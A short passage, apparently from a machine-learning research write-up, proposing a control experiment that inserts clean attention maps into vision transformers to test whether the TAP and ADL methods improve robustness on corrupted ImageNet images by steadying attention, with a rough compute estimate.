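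The test needs a control, because clean attention maps contain information about the clean image. With eight heads in each of 16 layers, the maps hold about 4.9 million weights, and their pattern may reveal the object's shape. The control would insert these maps while the model processes pure noise. Any accuracy above 0.1%, the rate for guessing among 1,000 classes, would then come from the maps alone.

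The same procedure could test whether TAP and ADL work by steadying attention. If they do, giving both the baseline and the modified model their own clean maps should remove most of the modified model's lead on corrupted images. If the lead remains, it comes from better features. The full benchmark has 3.75 million corrupted images. Running one condition, with a clean pass for each corrupted one, takes as many forward passes as about six epochs of ImageNet training, compared with the 300 epochs for which Guo and colleagues trained each model.
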